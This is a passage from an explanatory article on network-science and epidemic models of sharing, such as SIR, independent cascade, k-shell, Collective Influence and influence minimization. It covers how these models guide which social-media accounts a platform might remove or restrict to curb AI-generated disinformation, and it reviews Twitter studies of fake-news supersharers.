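# Targeting influential accounts to limit AI-generated disinformation: where epidemic models of spreading stop applying

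## What does an epidemic model assume about sharing online?

Targeting influential accounts is a way to slow the spread of false material on a social network by acting on a few of the accounts that pass it on. The idea comes from network science, the study of systems made of points and the links between them, and uses mathematical models that epidemiologists built for infectious disease. Researchers use those models to estimate how far a post will spread and how much removing certain accounts would reduce that spread. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has given the idea a new use because deceptive posts now cost very little to make.

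A platform cannot act on everyone who shares a false post, because most of them are ordinary users, reviewers have limited time, and every mistake silences somebody. Suppose it can act on a thousand accounts out of a hundred million. It would want to choose the thousand whose removal or restriction would most reduce the reach of AI-generated disinformation.

### Disinformation, and what a platform can do about it

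The European Commission defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or to secure economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent. A post that a campaign writes as disinformation becomes misinformation when someone shares it in good faith.

AI-generated disinformation is false or misleading material that someone made with generative AI and spread in order to deceive. This excludes true posts made with AI, as well as falsehoods that AI systems produce without anyone intending them. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Google, separates deliberate campaigns from these accidental errors but treats both as threats because their effect on readers is much the same.

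Intent is the awkward part of that definition because it is hard to prove. Bleyer-Simon and Reviglio (2024), in *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies*, compared European definitions with the rules of very large online platforms (VLOPs) and found that most platform policies leave intent out. TrustLab, which assessed the EU's code of practice on disinformation for the European Commission, counted "mis/disinformation" together. Much of the research also combines the two, so a study of "misinformation" usually covers both deceivers and the people they deceived. Bleyer-Simon and Reviglio also point out that sharing falsehoods is legal in most cases, so a platform that acts on them is usually enforcing its own rules.

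The main actions open to it appear in the EU's Digital Services Act, whose text the Council of the EU published. Under the Act, content moderation includes:

- suspending or terminating an account;
- removing a post or disabling access to it;
- demotion, which leaves a post up but makes it less visible;
- demonetisation, which cuts off the money a post or account earns.

Labelling AI-generated content is another option. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required labels on deepfakes and some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, and the grace period for AI systems already on the market ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Readers can learn from these labels how a post was made, but not whether it is false.

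### Two models of spreading

The comparison with disease appealed to people because public health officials with too few vaccine doses have the same kind of allocation problem as a platform with too few reviewers, and they already had mathematics for it. Johnson, Velásquez and colleagues observe in *Covid-19 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula* (2020) that the World Health Organization's word "infodemic" is attractive because it suggests borrowing policies from epidemiology. A marketer and a moderator can also start from the same ranking of spreaders, since Pei, Morone and Makse note in *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (2018) that such a ranking helps whether the aim is to speed something up or to confine it.

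The older of the two standard models is the susceptible-infectious-recovered model, or SIR, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Comparison Between Independent Cascade and Susceptible-Infected-Recovered Models*, set out a version that runs in rounds on a network. Translated into sharing on a platform, it goes like this:

1. One account posts an item. Every other account is susceptible, meaning that it has not shared the item but could.
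2. In each round, every infectious account (one whose post is still in circulation) has a chance of passing the item to each susceptible follower. The follower shares it with probability β.
3. At the end of the round, each account that was infectious recovers with probability γ. On a platform this means that newer posts have buried its share. It never shares that item again.
4. The process stops when no infectious accounts remain. The recovered accounts are then all the accounts that ever shared the item.

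A person is "infectious" in this model when they share a false post, whether or not they believe it. Someone who reads the post, believes it and tells nobody still counts as susceptible. The model therefore measures reach by counting sharers, and a platform that cares about viewers has to estimate their number from the number of sharers.

The independent cascade model leaves out waiting times. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos described it in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), crediting earlier work by Goldenberg, Libai and Muller. Their application was viral marketing, where a company wants to know which customers should get free samples. When an account first shares an item, it gets a single chance to make each neighbour share it too, with a fixed probability of success that doesn't depend on what has happened so far. The cascade, meaning all the shares that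 descend from the original post, ends when a round produces no new sharers.

SIR and the independent cascade are closely related. If every infectious account recovers after exactly one round, as in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks* (Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues, 2010), SIR is an independent cascade with the same probability on every link. If accounts stay infectious for longer, Liu and colleagues sum the chances over all rounds to get the probability p that an account ever infects a given neighbour. The sum simplifies to p = β / (β + γ − βγ). With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, p is about 0.18.

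However, using that p in the independent cascade model doesn't quite reproduce SIR. In SIR, each of an author's followers is more likely to share a post that happens to stay visible for a long time, so their decisions to share are correlated. Liu and colleagues proved that this correlation never increases the expected number of sharers, and that on some networks it reduces the number greatly. The best accounts to start from can also differ between the two models. The choice of model therefore matters somewhat, whether or not either describes a real platform.

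Kempe and colleagues also described the cascade in a way that makes the effect of removing accounts easy to see. Since each link gets one attempt with a fixed probability, one can draw every link's outcome at random before the process begins and erase the links that fail. The cascade is then every account that can be reached from the original poster along the remaining links. Removing an account deletes its links, so any account that had no other route to the original poster never shares the item. Modellers still treat removal this way. *A Network Science Perspective on Evaluating Deep Graph Generative Models* (2026) uses one SIR process for both epidemics and misinformation, and immunises a node by deleting it from the network at time zero.

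### The sharing ratio

Much of what these models predict depends on the sharing ratio, R, the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces. It is the counterpart of the reproduction number in epidemiology.

When R is below 1, the mean size of a cascade follows in two lines. Call the mean size m, counting the original poster as one sharer. On average R accounts share directly from that poster, and each of them starts a smaller cascade that obeys the same rules and so also has mean size m. Therefore

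m = 1 + R × m, which gives m = 1 / (1 − R).

Adding up the generations, 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on, gives the same answer. If R = 0.8, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 sharers, and if R = 0.5, it is 2.

Under this formula, the same reduction in R shrinks the mean cascade much more when R is close to 1, which matters for moderation. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the mean cascade, from 10 sharers to 5, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the mean only from 2 to about 1.7. When R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value. A cascade may still die out by chance, but if it survives its first few generations, it grows until it starts to run out of accounts that have not yet shared.

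Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, measured the ratio directly by reconstructing who had retweeted whom and dividing the number of retweets in each generation by the number in the generation before. The ratio settled below 1 in both of their datasets, at 0.90 for 39,547 cascades of web links from October 2010 and at 0.46 for 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage. The formula gives mean cascade sizes of 10 and 1.9, but these are rough estimates because the data left out posts that nobody retweeted and the first generation behaved differently from the later ones.

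That first generation can be modeled separately. If the original post gets *a* direct reshares on average, and each later sharer prompts an average of R more, with R < 1, the mean cascade size is 1 + *a* / (1 − R). For an account that averages 100 direct reshares, with R = 0.8, the mean is 501 sharers. A prominent account can therefore reach many people even when each later round of resharing is, on average, smaller than the one before.

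Mean cascade size also doesn't show how unevenly posts spread. Lerman (2016), in *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits*, reviewed studies of several platforms in which the vast majority of cascades were tiny and ended within one step of the source. A mean of 5 can come from many posts that hardly spread and a few that reached thousands.

Another way to estimate the ratio is to fit the SIR curve to daily totals, which doesn't require knowing who shared from whom. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) does this for health misinformation. Here β is now the rate of transmission and γ the rate at which users stop sharing, so the ratio is β/γ. Fitting can produce badly wrong estimates. *The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic* (2020) fits each platform separately and reports a ratio of around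 100 for Instagram, which it describes as unrealistic. The number of new users posting there had jumped abruptly, and a smooth epidemic curve can fit such a jump only if the ratio is enormous. Counting reshares is safer where the records allow it.

What makes R large or small? Part of the answer is how persuasive the item is, and part is the shape of the network. Macdonald, Shakarian and colleagues (2012), in *Spreaders in the Network SIR Model*, give the standard result for a randomly connected network:

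R = β × (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩

Here k is the number of links an account has and the angle brackets mean an average over all accounts. The square is there because well-connected accounts count twice over: an item is more likely to arrive at them, and it has more ways out once it does. (The subtraction removes the link it came in by.)

In an invented example where every account has 10 links, the fraction equals 9, and an item needs β above 0.11 to get R past 1. If one account in every hundred has 1,000 links instead, the fraction rises to about 506, and a β of 0.002 is enough. In the model, one per cent of accounts can therefore make the difference between an item that dies out and one that spreads widely, and the case for targeting rests on this. Ranking methods are used to find those accounts in a real network, where the number of links is not always the best guide.

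The moderation actions affect different parts of this calculation. Suspending an account removes it and its links from the network. Demotion leaves the links but makes sharing along them less likely, and a label may do the same if it makes readers hesitate. Demonetisation reduces the motive to post at all, so it mostly affects introductions, the new posts that each start their own cascade. If cascades do not interfere with one another, a campaign that makes 100 introductions at R = 0.5 gets 200 sharers on average. A platform could halve that total by halving the introductions or by reducing R to zero. Halving R to 0.25 would still leave about 133 sharers.

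### Six assumptions

The calculations above, and the rankings people derive from them, depend on assumptions that are easy to miss because most are built into the set-up. Each assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but each may or may not hold for AI-generated disinformation.

1. **One item spreads at a time.** An account is susceptible or infectious with respect to a single post. Nothing competes with that post for attention, and a reworded copy is a different item altogether.
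2. **Exposure runs along known links.** Only a sharer's neighbours can catch the item, so a map of who follows whom is also a map of who can be exposed. Feeds that recommend posts from strangers add routes that are missing from the map.
3. **Each contact acts independently.** If one exposure leads to a share with probability μ, then k exposures do so with probability 1 − (1 − μ)^k, the formula Lerman gives. At μ = 0.02, five exposures give 9.6 per cent, almost five times the chance from one. People in the model never tire of a story, and never wait until a crowd of friends has shared it.
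4. **The network stays fixed.** The links at the start are the links at the end. Followers of a deleted account do not go looking for a similar one.
5. **Nobody replaces a removed account.** Immunity lasts in SIR, and a deleted node stays deleted. The person behind a suspended account can open another.
6. **There is one platform.** The item has nowhere else to go, and it cannot come back from somewhere the moderators do not control.

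## Which accounts do the models say to remove?

If all six assumptions held, a platform with a full map of its accounts and links could compute a removal list. The list would depend on the aim, and researchers have pursued two that are easy to confuse. One is to find the best spreaders, the set of accounts from which an item would spread to the most people, as a marketer would want. The other is to find the best blockers, the set of accounts whose removal would most reduce the spread of items that started elsewhere, as a vaccination planner would want. It is less obvious what a moderator wants, and some prominent work in the field treats the two lists as one.

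### Counting links

The simplest method is to count each account's links and remove accounts in order, starting with the most linked, until the budget runs out. Pei and colleagues describe a refinement that recounts the links after every removal, because deleting a hub (an account with very many links) also removes a link from each of its neighbours. Counting links takes little computation on a network of any size.

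A constructed example shows how much it can achieve. Take a large network that someone has wired at random, in which 990 of every thousand accounts have 4 links and the other 10 have 200. Let T be the probability that a sharer ever gets a given neighbour to share. The mean number of links is 5.96 and the mean of its square is 415.84, so

R = T × (415.84 − 5.96) / 5.96 = 68.8 × T

At T = 0.05, R is about 3.4, well above 1.

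Removing the ten hubs in every thousand accounts also removes about a third of each ordinary account's links, because the hubs held 2,000 of the 5,960 link ends. An item that reaches an ordinary account then has, on average, about two other links to leave by instead of three, so R falls to 0.05 × 1.99, or about 0.10.

Hubs count so heavily because of the squared term. An account with k links has k × (k − 1) routes in by one link and out by another, so an ordinary account has 12 and a hub has 39,800. A hub has 50 times as many links as an ordinary account but more than 3,300 times as many routes, and the ten hubs account for 97 per cent of all the routes in their thousand. In a random network, R is T times the number of routes through the remaining accounts, divided by the original number of link ends. Removing each hub therefore lowers R by 0.33, while removing an ordinary account lowers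 it by 0.0001.

| Removed from every thousand accounts | R at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 |
| 10 accounts picked at random | 3.4 |
| 1 hub | 3.1 |
| 5 hubs | 1.8 |
| 8 hubs | 0.77 |
| 10 hubs | 0.10 |

To push R below 1 by removing accounts at random, the platform would have to remove 71 per cent of them.

The same sum gives the critical value of the sharing probability T, at which R equals 1 and items start to spread widely. *Exact solutions of epidemic models on networks* derives this value for random networks. Here it is 1.5 per cent with the hubs in place and about 50 per cent without them. In some networks the hubs are so large that the mean of k² grows without limit as the network grows. The critical value then falls to zero, as the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains, and even an item that hardly anyone wants to share can spread. *The spread of epidemic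 disease on networks* concludes that changing the behaviour of the most active members may limit an outbreak of disease much better than targeting everyone.

All of this assumes that accounts are linked at random. Two accounts with the same number of links can have very different positions in a real network, and most of the other methods are meant to account for that.

### Pruning down to the core

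Imagine a hub with 50 followers who have no other links, joined to the rest of the network through one more account. It has 51 links, but an item that starts there mostly reaches people who cannot pass it on. Kitsak and colleagues proposed ranking accounts by k-shell, a measure that places such a hub at the very edge of the network. The procedure works by pruning:

1. Remove every account with one link. Some of the others now have only one link left, so remove those too, and continue until every remaining account has at least two. The removed accounts form shell 1.
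2. Do the same with accounts that have two links or fewer. They form shell 2.
3. Carry on upwards until no accounts are left. The last shell is the core.

The hub with 51 links is in shell 1, because removing its 50 followers leaves it with a single link. Five accounts that all link to one another are in shell 4, even if each has only four links.

Kitsak and colleagues tested the ranking by simulating SIR from single starting points in four networks: friendships among 3.4 million members of the blogging site LiveJournal, email contacts in a university department, contacts among hospital patients in Sweden, and actors who had appeared together in adult films. Outbreaks that started in the same shell reached similar sizes, however many links the starting person had. Many hubs were in outer shells and spread poorly. When the researchers rewired a network at random but kept everyone's number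 of links the same, all the hubs moved into the core, and ranking people by shell gave the same information as ranking them by number of links. K-shell pruning would therefore add nothing to counting links in the constructed network above.

Pei and colleagues also found some evidence for k-shell in records of real sharing from LiveJournal, Facebook, Twitter and the journals of the American Physical Society. K-shell predicted an account's influence better than the number of incoming links did. But their measure of influence is generous. They merged all the recorded sharing into one map and followed it outwards from each account, so if B once passed on something from A, and C once passed on something else from B, A gets credit for reaching C. They also note that the ranking is coarse and sometimes puts millions of accounts in one shell. A platform that can act on only a thousand accounts would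 need a finer ranking to choose among them.

The core also does not always spread well. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2014), in *Core-like groups result in invalidation of identifying super-spreader by k-shell decomposition*, ran the same kind of simulation on nine networks. They measured how much smaller the average outbreak was when it started from the accounts ranked highest by k-shell than from the accounts that spread furthest. The shortfall was under 6 per cent in three networks and above 20 per cent in three others, while results for the remaining three were mixed. In the three networks with the largest shortfalls, the figure for the innermost core exceeded 40 per cent, much worse than for accounts ranked by number of links. The cores in these networks were small cliques whose members had between about 70 and nearly 100 per cent of their links with one another, whereas a true core had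 60 per cent or more of its links with the outer shells. After random rewiring broke up the cliques, the k-shell ranking worked well.

That failure matters to moderators because cliques are easy to make. Any 40 accounts that all follow one another will be in shell 39 or higher, even if nobody else follows them. A campaign could put its own accounts in a high shell by accident, and a prankster could do the same deliberately.

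### Choosing a set instead of a list

Even if a ranking of single accounts is perfect, the top accounts can make a poor set. Kitsak and colleagues started outbreaks from several points at once in the hospital network. Outbreaks from the points with the most links now spread further than those from points in the highest shell, because points in the highest shell cluster together and reach the same people. Outbreaks spread further still when no two starting points were directly linked.

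Kempe and colleagues dealt with the overlap head on. In their influence maximization problem, the planner has a network, a spreading model and a budget of n starting accounts, and wants the set with the largest expected number of sharers. Finding the exact best set is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a vast family of problems for which nobody knows one. Their greedy algorithm settles for a good set:

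1. For every account, simulate many cascades from that account alone, and choose the one with the highest average reach.
2. For every other account, simulate cascades that start from the chosen account and this one together. Add whichever account raises the average most.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out.

This method is guaranteed to get at least 63 per cent of the reach of the best possible set, minus a small allowance for simulation error. The guarantee holds because of diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. If the outcome on every link is fixed in advance, each starting account reaches a definite group of others, and a set reaches every account in any of those groups. A new account adds only those that the set doesn't already reach, so its contribution can shrink as the set grows but never rise.

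The 63 per cent figure then follows from a short argument. Suppose the best set of n accounts would reach M people and the greedy set so far reaches fewer. Adding all n of the best accounts to the greedy set would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/n of it by itself. The next greedy choice is at least as good as that one, so each step leaves at most a fraction (1 − 1/n) of the gap. After n steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of M. This is always below 1/e, or about 37 per cent, so the greedy set reaches at least 63 per cent of M.

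Kempe and colleagues tried the greedy algorithm on a network of 10,748 physicists, linked by co-authorship. In a model where people adopt something once enough of their neighbours have, the set it chose reached about 18 per cent more people than the same number of best-connected physicists. In the independent cascade model with a sharing probability of 10 per cent, one well-chosen starter reached almost a quarter of the network. Adding more hubs added almost nothing to that reach, because the first starter's cascade already reached them. Beyond 12 starters, physicists picked at random did better than the hubs, since some of them were in parts of the network that the first cascade missed.

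The guarantee is about reach in the model, so it depends on the accuracy of the map and the sharing probabilities. It also applies to choosing accounts to start cascades, so a moderator who uses the output as a removal list is assuming that the accounts best placed to start a cascade are also the best ones to remove.

### Breaking the network apart

In *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, Morone and Makse (2015) looked for the smallest set of accounts whose removal breaks a network into small disconnected pieces, a problem known as optimal percolation. If no large connected piece is left, nothing can spread far, wherever it starts and however eager people are to share it.

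Their method gives every account a score called Collective Influence. Choose a distance ℓ, find all the accounts exactly ℓ steps away from account i, and compute

CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × the sum of (kⱼ − 1) over those accounts j

The method removes the account with the highest score, subtracts one from each neighbour's link count, recalculates the scores, and repeats until no large connected piece of the network remains. With ℓ set to zero, it reduces to ranking accounts by number of links.

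An account with few links can score very highly. With ℓ = 1, an account linked to five hubs of 101 links each scores 4 × 500 = 2,000, while an account linked to 30 people with two links each scores 29 × 30 = 870. Morone and Makse call accounts like the first "weak nodes". They are brokers with few links of their own, so a ranking by popularity would miss them.

On a network of Twitter users, Collective Influence (with ℓ = 5) broke up the large piece, while removing the same number of accounts by the other rankings still left between 30 and 70 per cent of the network connected. Those rankings needed about 50 per cent more removals to break it up. Many Twitter hubs link to one another, so removing all of them is partly wasted effort. Collective Influence also did better than the other rankings on a network of phone calls among 14 million people in Mexico. The theory behind it is exact only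 for random networks with few short loops. Pei and colleagues report that later methods found even smaller sets, but often needed more computation.

Breaking a network apart, however, means removing enough accounts to stop even an item that everyone shares on sight (T = 1). In the constructed network, removing eight hubs per thousand accounts is enough to stop an item with T = 0.05. To break that network apart, the platform would have to remove all ten hubs and, if it picked at random, about 490 ordinary accounts as well. A careful choice would need fewer, but still far more than eight. A platform that only wants to bring R below 1 for the items people actually share can remove far fewer accounts, and the best ones to remove for that purpose may not be the ones that hold the network together.

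### Blocking when the source is known

Collective Influence selects accounts to remove without knowing where a false post will start. Often, though, the post is already circulating and a moderator knows which accounts introduced it. Computer scientists call the resulting problem influence minimization. The task is to choose which other accounts to remove, up to a fixed number, so that the post's expected reach falls as far as possible.

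*Efficient Influence Minimization via Source-Integrated Sampling* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives a small example of why choosing accounts to remove is harder than choosing accounts to start a spread. A source has two followers, a and b, and each shares its post with probability 1/2. If either of them shares it, so does t, and then so does u. The expected number of sharers, including the source, is 3.5. Removing t lowers this number by 1.5, more than any other single removal. Removing a or b alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 2.5, because the post can then no longer reach t.

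Here the returns can increase, because removing b saves 1 by itself but 1.5 after a is removed. A greedy algorithm would remove t first, and removing a or b would then save only another 0.5. Its total would be 2.0, whereas removing a and b would save 2.5. The loss is modest here, but the 63 per cent guarantee no longer holds because its proof requires diminishing returns.

Chen and Wang work around the difficulty by having the greedy algorithm count only the people whom at least one blocker would protect on its own, a count that does have diminishing returns. They then test the chosen set on fresh simulations, which also give an upper limit on what any set could achieve. In all their test runs, they could certify that the chosen set did at least 60 per cent as well as the best possible set.

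One test used a network of 1.13 million YouTube users, with ten sources drawn at random from the 200 accounts with the most outgoing links. Removing 100 other users cut the expected reach from about 80,900 to 45,100, or 44 per cent. The first 20 removals accounted for more than half of that reduction. The computation took 2.3 seconds, compared with more than 22 minutes for the fastest earlier method that finished.

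Those numbers come from simulating how an item spreads on a real network. Nobody had measured how often these users share anything. Chen and Wang followed a convention in this literature and assigned each link a probability of one divided by the number of links leading to the recipient. An account with one incoming link is therefore certain to share whatever arrives along it, while an account with a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing what arrives along any one of them. For one network, from the film site Flixster, they had probabilities learned from users' logged activity. Removing 100 of its 28,843 users spared about 540 from a simulated cascade.

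The number of accounts that receive the item directly from its sources also matters. In one file-sharing network, only 96 accounts could receive it directly from the ten sources, so a limit of 100 removals was enough to cover them all, and the item did not spread. It is easy to isolate an obscure source this way, but not one with a million followers.

Chen and Wang choose which accounts to remove before the cascade begins, though other researchers revise their choices as it unfolds. Chen and Wang's objective also treats everyone as equally important to protect. Zahoor, Bashir and Gillani (2026) criticise this assumption in *From Propagation to Protection* because some people are much more vulnerable to harm than others. A platform could give each person a weight. Kempe and colleagues showed that the greedy guarantee for choosing starters still holds with weights, but someone would have to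 decide on the weights.

### Best spreaders and best blockers are different accounts

The accounts that hold a network together may not be the best places to start a cascade. Morone and Makse call these accounts "influencers" and present them as useful both for removal and for starting a cascade. Pei, Morone and Makse are more careful in their later review, where they say the two problems coincide exactly only in a model where people share an item once all but one of their neighbours have shared it. Few people behave that way, so the accounts to remove and the accounts to start from can differ in practice.

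Two simple cases show how the list of best accounts to remove can differ from the list of best starting points. If two communities of 500 accounts each are joined only by one account with a single link into each, removing that account keeps every item inside the community where it began. But the account is a poor starting point, because with T = 0.05 its posts get no shares nine times out of ten. A celebrity with a million followers who follows nobody is an excellent starting point. But other accounts' posts never reach the celebrity along a link, so removing the celebrity's account does nothing to slow items that began with somebody else.

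Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, checked whether 51 real networks behave the same way. The networks had between 32 and 9,875 nodes and included friendships, emails, blogs, airports, proteins and a power grid. For each network, they found the best blockers with Collective Influence and with a rival method, and the best spreaders with a fast version of the greedy algorithm under the independent cascade model. They set the sharing probability at the critical value, where they expected the choice of starting points to matter most.

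The two sets had few members in common. Different accounts might still spread equally well, so Radicchi and Castellano also started simulated cascades from the blockers. Cascades from a full set of blockers, large enough to break the network apart, often reached fewer people than cascades from the same number of accounts picked at random. The accounts with the most links were much better starting points than those chosen by either blocking method. The results held at half and at double the critical probability.

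They also found that the best spreaders change with the sharing probability. The sets at half the critical value and at the critical value were similar, but the set at double the critical value was very different. The physicists' network suggests that this is because a starter mostly reaches its own neighbourhood when cascades are short, whereas when they are long, one starter sets off the big cascade and the others are useful only where it doesn't go. A ranking based only on the map cannot account for this, so the best spreaders for a dull rumour may not be the best for a gripping one.

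This is good evidence on a narrow point. The networks were small, and most had nothing to do with social media. More importantly for moderation, Radicchi and Castellano tested whether blockers make good starters, but not whether removing the best starters would contain an item that began elsewhere. Morone and Makse's Twitter result bears more directly on that second question, because the accounts with the most links are decent spreaders and removing them worked, though it took about 50% more removals. If a platform had to use a single list for both purposes, ranking accounts by number of links would be a reasonable compromise.

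### Rumours that stop at the hubs

In all the models so far, some accounts are better starting points than others, at least when sharing is not too easy. *Absence of influential spreaders in rumor dynamics* (Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno, 2011) studies a model where this isn't true. People in it are ignorants, who have not heard a rumour, spreaders, who are passing it on, or stiflers, who know it but no longer tell it. In SIR, an infectious person recovers after a while regardless of what the neighbours do, but here a spreader becomes a stifler on meeting someone who already knows the rumour. This rule reflects the idea that people stop telling a story once they find it is old news.

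Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno simulated this on four networks, including one of 87,569 Twitter users who took part in Spain's protests of May 2011. The rumour reached about the same share of the network wherever it started. Core accounts, which the paper calls firewalls, were among the first to stop spreading it, especially the best-connected ones. They have so many contacts that they soon reach someone who has already heard it.

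If real hubs behaved like that, removing them could do less good than an epidemic model predicts, and might even eliminate accounts that were helping to end the rumour. Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno did not simulate removals, so this is a guess. Their model also makes the extreme assumption that anyone who hears the rumour from a spreader starts spreading it. Kitsak and colleagues noted that in SIR, too, the starting point stops mattering when transmission is very easy.

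*Emergence of influential spreaders in modified rumor models* (Borge-Holthoefer, Meloni and colleagues, 2012) compared the rumour model's predictions with cascades recorded during the Spanish protests. The recorded cascades were larger when the person who started them was deeper in the network's core, but the model, run on the same Twitter network, predicted that the starter's position would make no difference. Two changes brought the model closer to the data. One made some people far more active than others. The other let people hear a rumour without repeating it, as most users of a social network do most of the time.

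So real networks probably do contain privileged spreaders. Using simulations to choose which accounts to remove is still risky, because a plausible change to the rule for when people stop spreading a message erased the ranking of accounts on the same network.

### Removing a source or cutting a relay

Influence maximization finds the accounts from which a planted false post would spread furthest. That helps a disinformation campaign choose where to plant its posts, but it is a poor guide to which accounts a moderator should suspend, because most of these accounts will never post disinformation. It makes no sense to suspend a popular cook because a lie from that account would travel far. The list might be useful for deciding which accounts to protect from hijacking, or whose posts to check first.

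The gain from removing an account depends on whether it is a source, which introduces disinformation, or a relay, which passes on what others introduced. Suspending a source prevents all of its future cascades, so the gain is the number of cascades it would have started times their mean size. Network position affects that size, but an account that never introduces disinformation has zero gain by this measure, however central it is. A platform can estimate much of this gain without mapping the network, by using how far the account's past posts spread, as rankings like the h-index do. Blocking methods estimate the gain from removing a relay, which is the part of other accounts' cascades that would have passed through it and could not have spread by another route.

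The constructed network illustrates the trade-off between suspending sources and suspending relays. When T is 0.01, R is 0.69 and cascades die out. A campaign that posts from one hub then has a mean cascade of 7.4 sharers. Suspending that account prevents all of its cascades. If the platform leaves it alone and suspends other hubs, one for every thousand accounts in the network, the mean cascade falls by about 18 per cent, to 6.1. That takes 100 suspensions in a network of 100,000 accounts, but it also shrinks cascades from sources the platform hasn't found. A platform limited to 100 suspensions should use them on known sources if the hundred worst account for more than roughly 18 per cent of the disinformation's reach, and otherwise on relays.

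That calculation leaves out the accurate posts and corrections that relays also spread. The model doesn't distinguish true posts from false ones, so removing the hubs shrinks the cascades of both by the same 18 per cent. Many relays are also people who shared something in good faith, which is a reason against suspending them even where the calculation favours it.

Removing sources raises a different problem, because platforms are reluctant to ban anyone without incontrovertible evidence and the origin of a cascade is often uncertain, as Amoruso, Anello and colleagues (2020) observe in *Contrasting the Spread of Misinformation in Online Social Networks*. Their own method for tracing sources succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in most simulated settings, which is useful for listing suspects but weak grounds for a ban. After identifying the likely sources, they therefore place "monitors"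 on other accounts, chosen to intercept false items from the suspects before they reach many people. Each monitor recognises and blocks those items but lets everything else through.

This division suits moderation better than a single removal list. If a platform can show that an account keeps introducing disinformation, it should remove that account, which requires little network theory. If it can't, or if there are too many sources, influence minimization is the closest match among the models, provided that the platform takes "block" to mean stopping the item at the chosen relays while leaving their accounts in place.

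## Does removing the top spreaders of misinformation reduce its reach?

Targeting a few accounts can greatly reduce misinformation only if they spread a large part of it, as they did on Twitter (now X). Almost all the evidence comes from that platform, which used to let researchers collect posts in bulk, and most of it covers 2016 to 2022. These studies do not separate AI-generated posts from the rest.

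### A tiny share of accounts posts most of it

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and collected their posts from August to early December 2016. They counted links to fake news sites, defined as sites that look like news outlets but lack a newsroom's procedures for ensuring accuracy. About 16 accounts, or 0.1 per cent of the sample, posted 80 per cent of those links. The median account in that group tweeted 71 times a day, compared with about once every ten days for the median account in the whole sample.

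Sixteen people are too few to describe reliably. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, repeated the analysis with 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election. They found 2,107 "supersharers", 0.3 per cent of the panel, who posted 80 per cent of its links to fake news sites. The average supersharer was 58 years old, and 59 per cent were women. The researchers estimated that at most about 7 per cent of the accounts were bots. Three quarters of the average supersharer's posts were retweets, so most of these people mainly passed on what others had posted, and they seem to have retweeted by hand.

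Supersharers posted 80 per cent of the panel's fake news but supplied a smaller share of what people could see. About 5 per cent of the panel followed a supersharer, and supersharers supplied 24 per cent of the fake news available to the average follower from the accounts that person followed. Suspending all 2,107 would therefore have left that follower with about three quarters of the fake news, even if nobody else had changed their behaviour. Other accounts, many of them presumably outside the panel, supplied the rest.

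Heavy sharing persists from month to month. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues identified 1,639 supersharers from August's posts alone, and these people posted 67 per cent of the panel's fake news links between September and November. A platform could also limit how much these people share without suspending them. In a simulation by Grinberg and colleagues, a limit of 20 political links a day removed 32 per cent of the fake news content and affected only 1 per cent of what other people posted.

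All of these figures depend on judging a link by the site it leads to. When Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked 50 tweets that linked to fake news sites, they could trace the main claim of 17 to a falsehood that fact-checkers had already documented. The other 33 claims may also have been false, but counting links to fake news sites does not measure how many false statements were shared. Much of the later work has the same weakness.

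### Ranking accounts by their record

Supersharers mostly pass on what other people write, but DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, looked for accounts whose own posts get passed on. From a 10 per cent sample of all public tweets between January and October 2020, they kept the 2.4 million that linked to any of 738 low-credibility sites. They ranked the 47,012 accounts that had written at least one such post using data from January and February, then used the next eight months to test how well each ranking predicted which accounts would spread the most low-credibility content.

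They compared four rankings:

- **Popularity** is the account's average number of followers.
- **Influence** is the total number of retweets that its low-credibility posts received.
- **Bot Score** is a program's estimate of how likely the account is to be automated.
- **The h-index** is the largest number h such that the account has h low-credibility posts, each retweeted at least h times.

The h-index comes from academia, where it counts papers and citations. To work it out, sort an account's misleading posts from most reshared to least, and go down the list for as long as each post has at least as many reshares as its position. Here are three invented accounts:

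| Account | Reshares of each misleading post | Influence | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| B | 90, 40, 6, 3, 1 | 140 | 3 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 6 |

Account B has an h-index of 3 because its third post has 6 reshares but its fourth has only 3, and an h-index of 4 would require at least 4. Account A ranks first by Influence because of one post with an enormous number of reshares, but last by h-index, which favours accounts that repeatedly get many reshares.

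DeVerna and colleagues tested the rankings with a dismantling analysis. They deleted accounts from the March-to-October records one at a time, in ranked order. Deleting account i removed this fraction of the total:

Mᵢ = reshares of account i's low-credibility posts / reshares of all low-credibility posts

Deleting the top ten accounts by h-index removed 34.6 per cent of the reshares, and deleting the top ten by Influence removed 34.3 per cent. Deleting the top ten from a perfect ranking, made with knowledge of the following eight months, would have removed 38.1 per cent. The top thousand accounts were responsible for 73 to 78 per cent.

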